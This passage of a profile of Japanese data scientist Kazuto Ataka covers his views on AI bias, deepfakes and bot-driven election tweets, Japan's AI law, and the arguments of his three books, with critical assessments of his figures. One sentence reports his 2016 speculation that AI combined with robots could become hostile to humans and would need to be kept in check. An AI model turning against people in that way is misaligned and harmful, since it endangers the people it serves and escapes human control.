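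He told the ministry that AI models copy the distortions of the society that produced their training data. He cited one of Google's image collections, in which labels for marriage were a hundred times as common for women as for men. He also said that deepfakes that neither people nor AI could detect were already circulating in large numbers, and that messaging apps were a breeding ground for false information.

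His most detailed example was the 2014 general election. A German study had examined 542,584 political tweets from the campaign and found that bots had produced 143,860 (26.5%) by altering existing posts. The bots, fairly crude programs from long before ChatGPT, had started with 3,722 extreme posts and produced an average of about 38 altered versions of each.

Ataka treated trust and acceptability as separate tests for information, because true information can still be unfit to pass on. He also thought the boundaries of both move over time, so a filter may be out of date a decade later.

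He argued that schools should teach people about these risks. Waiting until university would be too late, he said, because the half of the population that does not go also needs this knowledge. This is probably his best argument for starting in school, since false information reaches people whether or not their jobs involve data.

He proposed no AI regulation in that presentation. Japan has since passed an AI law, fully in force since September 2025, which One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation") describes as having 28 articles and no penalties. Only one article is effectively addressed to companies, and most of the practical rules are in guidelines. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a plan that calls for constant review of the system. Ataka's emphasis on education in 2023 does not show whether he favours such a light law, since he could want both better schools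 and stricter rules. CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*, updated in July 2026, describes him as actively involved in forming AI policy but does not give his view on regulation.

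## His three main books and their arguments

Ataka's first and best-known book, *Issue-Driven* (イシューからはじめよ, literally "Start from the issue", Eiji Press, 2010), is a guide to doing intellectual work well. *Shin Nihon* ("New Japan", NewsPicks Publishing, 2020) is about the Japanese economy in an age of data and AI, and *"Valley of the Wind"* (「風の谷」という希望, Eiji Press, 2025) is about the parts of the country that people are leaving.

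### Issue-Driven

The book probably grew out of Ataka's blog on neuroscience and marketing, where he wrote in October 2008 about how productive his American laboratory had been. Two years later, he devoted the book's introduction to what all excellent intellectual work has in common.

Ataka argues that the value of a piece of work depends on how much the question matters and how well the work answers it. Most people, he says, try to improve only the answer. They take whatever problem is in front of them and put in long hours, hoping that some of the work will turn out to matter. Ataka calls this the "dog's road". He wants people to choose the question first. An "issue", in his sense, has to matter to the decision at hand and be answerable, which rules out many interesting questions.

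The chapters follow the order of the work. After choosing the issue, you form a hypothesis about the answer, split it into smaller claims and arrange them as a story. Then, before you have any data, you sketch the charts that would support each claim. Finally, you run the analysis and present the result.

Suppose the annual profit of a chain of 20 cafés has fallen from ¥100 million to ¥50 million, and the owner wants to know what to do. The chain spends ¥30 million a year on coffee beans, so even a 10% discount would save only ¥3 million, however good the analysis. Whether to stay open in the evening matters more. Evening sales bring in ¥50 million after the cost of ingredients, but staff and electricity for those hours cost ¥80 million, so closing early would save about ¥30 million.

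The analyst's hypothesis is that only the cafés next to railway stations make money in the evening. The analyst first sketches a chart with one bar per café for evening profit, and so needs only each café's evening sales and costs. The data show that the six station cafés make ¥10 million between them and the other 14 lose ¥40 million. The analyst advises closing those 14 early, which recovers ¥40 million of the missing ¥50 million. If all 20 had lost money, the hypothesis would have been wrong and the whole chain should close early.

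This looks a lot like consulting practice, which Ataka knew from McKinsey. In slides from February 2017, he listed problem solving as part of a modern basic education, along with Japanese, English and data literacy. Problem solving included dividing a problem into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and asking "so what?" of each finding until it leads to a useful conclusion. He complained that new graduates could not define a problem or reach a conclusion, and did not know the difference between analysing numbers and lining them up.

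The method is weakest at the first step. The café analyst could compare the two questions because the numbers were already in the accounts. When nobody can predict what will work, trying everything may be better, as it was for the makers of the ElectricPk voltage sensor. Starting from a hypothesis also tempts people to look only for evidence that supports it. Ataka's review of his 2016 election forecast is a good example of how to resist this.

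The book has sold faster as it has aged. ad:tech tokyo gave more than 100,000 copies in 2016, and the publisher's description of *Shin Nihon* gave more than 300,000 in about 2020 or 2021. When Ataka brought out a revised edition in September 2024, the publisher put the total at 600,000, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue. (Publishers in Japan usually count copies printed, so sales may be somewhat lower.)

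The revised edition adds material on the role of management, the value of reading and two types of problem solving. In the first type, the goal is clear and the job is to close the gap, as with the cafés. In the second, someone first has to decide on the goal. *Shin Nihon* is mostly an attempt at the second type.

### Shin Nihon and the new source of wealth

Ataka had most of the argument of *Shin Nihon* ready three years before the book. He used the title for a TEDxTokyo talk in October 2016, and in February 2017 he showed an industry ministry panel 65 slides under the same name. The title seems to allude to the 2016 film *Shin Godzilla*. He quoted an official in the film who says that Japan rose by "scrap and build" and can rise again.

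The argument starts from the idea that data, computing power and information science are now freeing people from dull clerical work, much as engines, coal, oil and electricity freed people and animals from physical labour. Ataka expected this to happen much faster than most people thought, and showed photographs of New York in 1900 and in 1913, after cars had taken over from horses.

He then claimed that the "equation" that produces national wealth had changed. Companies had once competed on scale and efficiency within existing rules, but now they gained value by using technology to change how the world works, with investors paying for what they expected a company to become. His evidence was a ranking of companies by market value in December 2016. The company in sixth place, apparently Amazon, was worth $356 billion, about 356 times its annual profit of about $1 billion. The company in 29th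 place, apparently Toyota, was worth $178 billion, about 10 times its profit of $18 billion. Ataka concluded that wealth now comes from the ability to imagine something wild and give it form.

These prices are long out of date, but the pattern continued for years. Tesla passed Toyota in July 2020 to become the world's most valuable carmaker, as Ataka pointed out to an environment ministry council in 2023. A high share price doesn't necessarily mean a rich country, because it reflects a guess about future profits, which can be wrong, and the shareholders may live anywhere. Ataka's figures show convincingly that investors had changed what they paid for, but not that ordinary people's incomes follow.

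### Why he thought Japan had lost only the first round

According to Ataka, a country needs three things to compete in data and AI: data from many different services, great processing power, and enough first-rate scientists and engineers. He thought Japan was short of all three. Japanese rules held back car sharing, room sharing and payments between individuals. Electricity for data processing cost five to ten times as much as in the United States, according to a chart based partly on Yahoo Japan's own costs. In 2012 only 23% of Japanese students were in science and engineering, compared with 63% in South Korea and Germany by his count.

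His verdict was "Not even a competition". He compared Japan's position to that of 164 years earlier, in 1853, when American warships known as the Black Ships arrived to demand that the country open its ports. The book's second chapter is about how to take on the "second Black Ships".

He was nevertheless hopeful, because Japan had missed the start of the industrial revolution too.

| Stage | Industrial revolution | Data and AI, as Ataka saw it in 2017 |
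|---|---|---|
| New technology spreads | From 1750, without Japan | Under way; Japan badly beaten |
| Advanced uses of it | From 1900, with Japan taking part | From about 2025 |
| Whole systems built around it | From 1960 | From about 2035 |

Japan built successful car and electrical goods industries without inventing the engine or the power station. Ataka hoped it could likewise apply AI to industries it already knew, such as housing, cars and health care. For this it would need people who knew an industry and could use data.

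The analogy rests on one earlier case. It also has a weak point. A Japanese company could buy an engine, take it apart and build a better one, but a company that uses somebody else's AI model usually can't, and the companies that won the first round own much of the data and computing power needed for the second. His dates also look late, since he thought the "singularity" had probably arrived by March 2023, two years before the second stage was due to start.

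Ataka gave another reason for hope in August 2019, in slides for the internal affairs ministry. Productivity in some Japanese industries was so low that they had a lot of room to catch up. In 2015, an hour of work in wholesale and retail produced 3.17 times as much value in the United States as in Japan. In farming, forestry and fishing, the ratio was 41.2. Part of that gap comes from differences in land that software can't change. France and Germany are perhaps fairer comparisons, but their ratios were still 17.2 and 13.9.

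Ataka was optimistic about AI, but in his 2016 dialogue with Yano he raised the possibility that combining it with robots could produce something truly hostile to humans. He said society would have to work to keep the technology in check, as it had with genetic engineering.

### What he wanted Japan to change

The 2017 slides include an early version of the education proposals he later took to the education ministry. Unusually, he wanted to start by reforming Japanese lessons, because data skills are of little use to someone who cannot think or argue clearly. Pupils would spend less time on their impressions of a story, what a novelist meant and elaborate polite language. They would learn to analyse a text, find the problem in it and state their own view plainly.

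Ataka argued that if Japan lacked teachers, it should import them, as it had done with the Chinese monk Ganjin in the eighth century, European doctors and architects in the nineteenth, and the American quality expert W. Edwards Deming after 1945. He also said that the young had made almost all innovations, citing examples such as Einstein at 26 and Steve Jobs at 21. But he picked these famous successes himself, so they can't support "almost all".

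His case on research money is stronger. In 2014 the Japanese government's science and technology budget was $31 billion and the American government's was $142.8 billion. Japan spent a little over half as much per person. The gap in university endowments, the invested funds that help pay for universities' work, was far wider. In 2015 Harvard's endowment was $35.7 billion and the University of Tokyo's was $110 million.

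Ataka proposed a national endowment of ¥10 trillion for at most about ten leading research universities. Professional managers would aim for an average return of at least 7%, or ¥700 billion a year. Half of that would stay in the fund and the universities would spend the other ¥350 billion:

- ¥175 billion on pay for academics and support staff
- ¥87.5 billion on grants, including fees and living costs for doctoral students
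- ¥87.5 billion on renovating buildings

Japan has since created a university fund of about ¥10 trillion along the lines of this proposal, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency began investing it in 2022. Ataka sat on the expert panel on world-class research universities, where he could have pressed for such a fund, but how much he influenced its creation is unclear.

Ataka's argument ends with who gets public money. He put pensions at about ¥60 trillion a year and said that two-thirds of the ¥40 trillion in medical spending also went to retired people, whom he described as having served the nation well. The ¥350 billion a year for universities would be 0.4% of the combined total of about ¥87 trillion, so a very small shift in spending towards the young would cover it. But pensioners paid contributions towards their pensions, and many rely on them. Ataka asked the panel to consider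 the best use of the state's resources as a whole, without taking on the politically difficult task of listing payments to cut.

According to the library's record, Ataka's *Shin Nihon* reached 175,000 copies and won several prizes, including the overall award in a 2021 business book contest judged by readers. It also won a special prize for social design in the 2020 Business Book Awards. These prizes show that the book reached people in business, but not whether economists accept its account of national wealth.

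### The Valley of the Wind

*Shin Nihon* also introduced many readers to the idea that became Ataka's third book. By then he was worried about growth itself, and in the August 2019 slides, which share their main title with the 2025 book, he warned that the planet could not sustain growth if it continued in the old way.

In *Pursuit of Organizational and Societal Transformation Starting with Happiness*, a 2021 dialogue in Hitachi Hyoron, he told Yano that the idea had come to him about three years earlier, while he was meditating at a retreat at Kencho-ji, a temple in Kamakura. It struck him that if things went on as they were, only cities would be left, and he did not want that future. He saw no sense in abandoning places for lack of people just when machines were becoming able to do more of the work. He took the idea's name from Hayao Miyazaki's film *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*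 and named the future he wanted to avoid after *Blade Runner*.

The main obstacle is money. A road costs about the same to maintain for five hundred residents as for a thousand, so when half of them leave, the cost per person doubles. In 2018 the town of Ama, on an island in Shimane Prefecture, had a general budget of ¥5.83 billion for about 2,250 people, or ¥2.59 million each. Meguro, a crowded ward of Tokyo, spent ¥340,000 per resident. About 44% of Ama's budget came from a central government grant and another 27% from borrowing. Ataka compared these sums to a basic income, and said that several hundred of Japan's 1,741 municipalities cost ¥1 million or more per resident. These municipalities cannot continue if the cities become unable to pay for them.

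A town's budget also covers welfare, staff pay and debt, so roads and pipes account for only part of the ¥2.59 million. The cities also arguably owe the countryside something. Ataka himself told the environment ministry that the services Japan's forests provide, such as storing water and preventing landslides, are worth about 100 times as much as their timber. If that is even roughly right, the grants partly pay for those services, and high spending per resident is less alarming than it looks.

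His remedy is to make remote places much cheaper to run by taking them off the shared networks. A valley might produce its own power and treat its own water and waste, and health care would concentrate on preventing illness. His team asked whether a village needs water pipes at all, and whether people could "wear" a road instead of building one. Ataka's 2019 slides do not price any of these alternatives, so they do not show how far costs could fall.

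### Making remote places attractive

Cheap infrastructure would not be enough, because young people leave for the convenience and pleasures of the city. Ataka wants valleys that are beautiful enough, and have enough culture of their own, to compete. In 2023 he showed the environment ministry some sparsely populated places that do. Gordes, in the south of France, has 35 residents per square kilometre, and Pienza, in Tuscany, has 17. A farmhouse in England's Lake District was on sale for about ¥340 million. These examples show that an empty landscape can be valuable, but they are among the most famous landscapes in Europe, with fine buildings added over centuries, and most young families could not afford a house at that price.

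Raising children may be the hardest part. In 2015 Japan had 42 children under 15 per square kilometre, but the former mining town of Yubari had 0.7. Ataka thought such places had fallen below the minimum density for bringing up children. Adults can keep in touch with colleagues by video call, but he accepted that education depends on contact between people. He said his group was starting "from scratch" on whether education could work in a valley.

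He also wants to restore Japan's forests, which cover about 70% of the country. More than 60% of them are plantations, nearly all with a single layer of conifers, which lets rain run off quickly and leaves the soil fragile. He estimated that forestry in Gunma Prefecture loses ¥39 billion a year, earning about ¥2 billion from timber while spending ¥31 billion on forest management and ¥10 billion on forest roads. The ¥31 billion looks too high, because he multiplied 14,000 hectares by ¥2.23 million, a cost per hectare that includes planting, weeding and thinning. Foresters spread those jobs over decades, so they would not pay for all of them every year.

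COVID-19 increased interest in the project. Ataka coined the word *kaiso* (開疎, "open and sparse") for a way of living with more fresh air and more distance between people, and local governments began to contact him. He did not want to empty the cities, because he thought they were essential for supporting the valleys, and he suggested bringing *kaiso* to them too, for instance by turning underused station car parks into parkland. The fear of infection has since faded, which removes one reason people had for moving out, but the cost problem remains.

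The project's organisation is A Worthy Tomorrow (残すに値する未来), a general incorporated association. Ataka was its representative director by June 2023 and still was in July 2026, according to CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*. In May 2021 he spoke on its theme, a "future worth leaving", to the growth strategy council of Toyama Prefecture, where he was born in 1968. Ataka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) discussed the project in *Vision for Creating Valley of the Wind*, an eight-page article in the journal *Environmental Information Science*.

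There is much less to report from the ground. In 2021 Ataka said that some local authorities were already building his ideas into their plans, and that he had heard from areas hit by the 2011 earthquake and from overseas. He named none of them, and said his own group was still working out what the problems were. Two years later, the model places in his environment ministry slides were all European. He has said that restoring a forest takes at least 50 years and that the movement will need 200 or more, so it is early to call the project a failure. But published accounts from a single valley would show within a few years whether off-grid services cost less, a claim the rest of the plan depends on.
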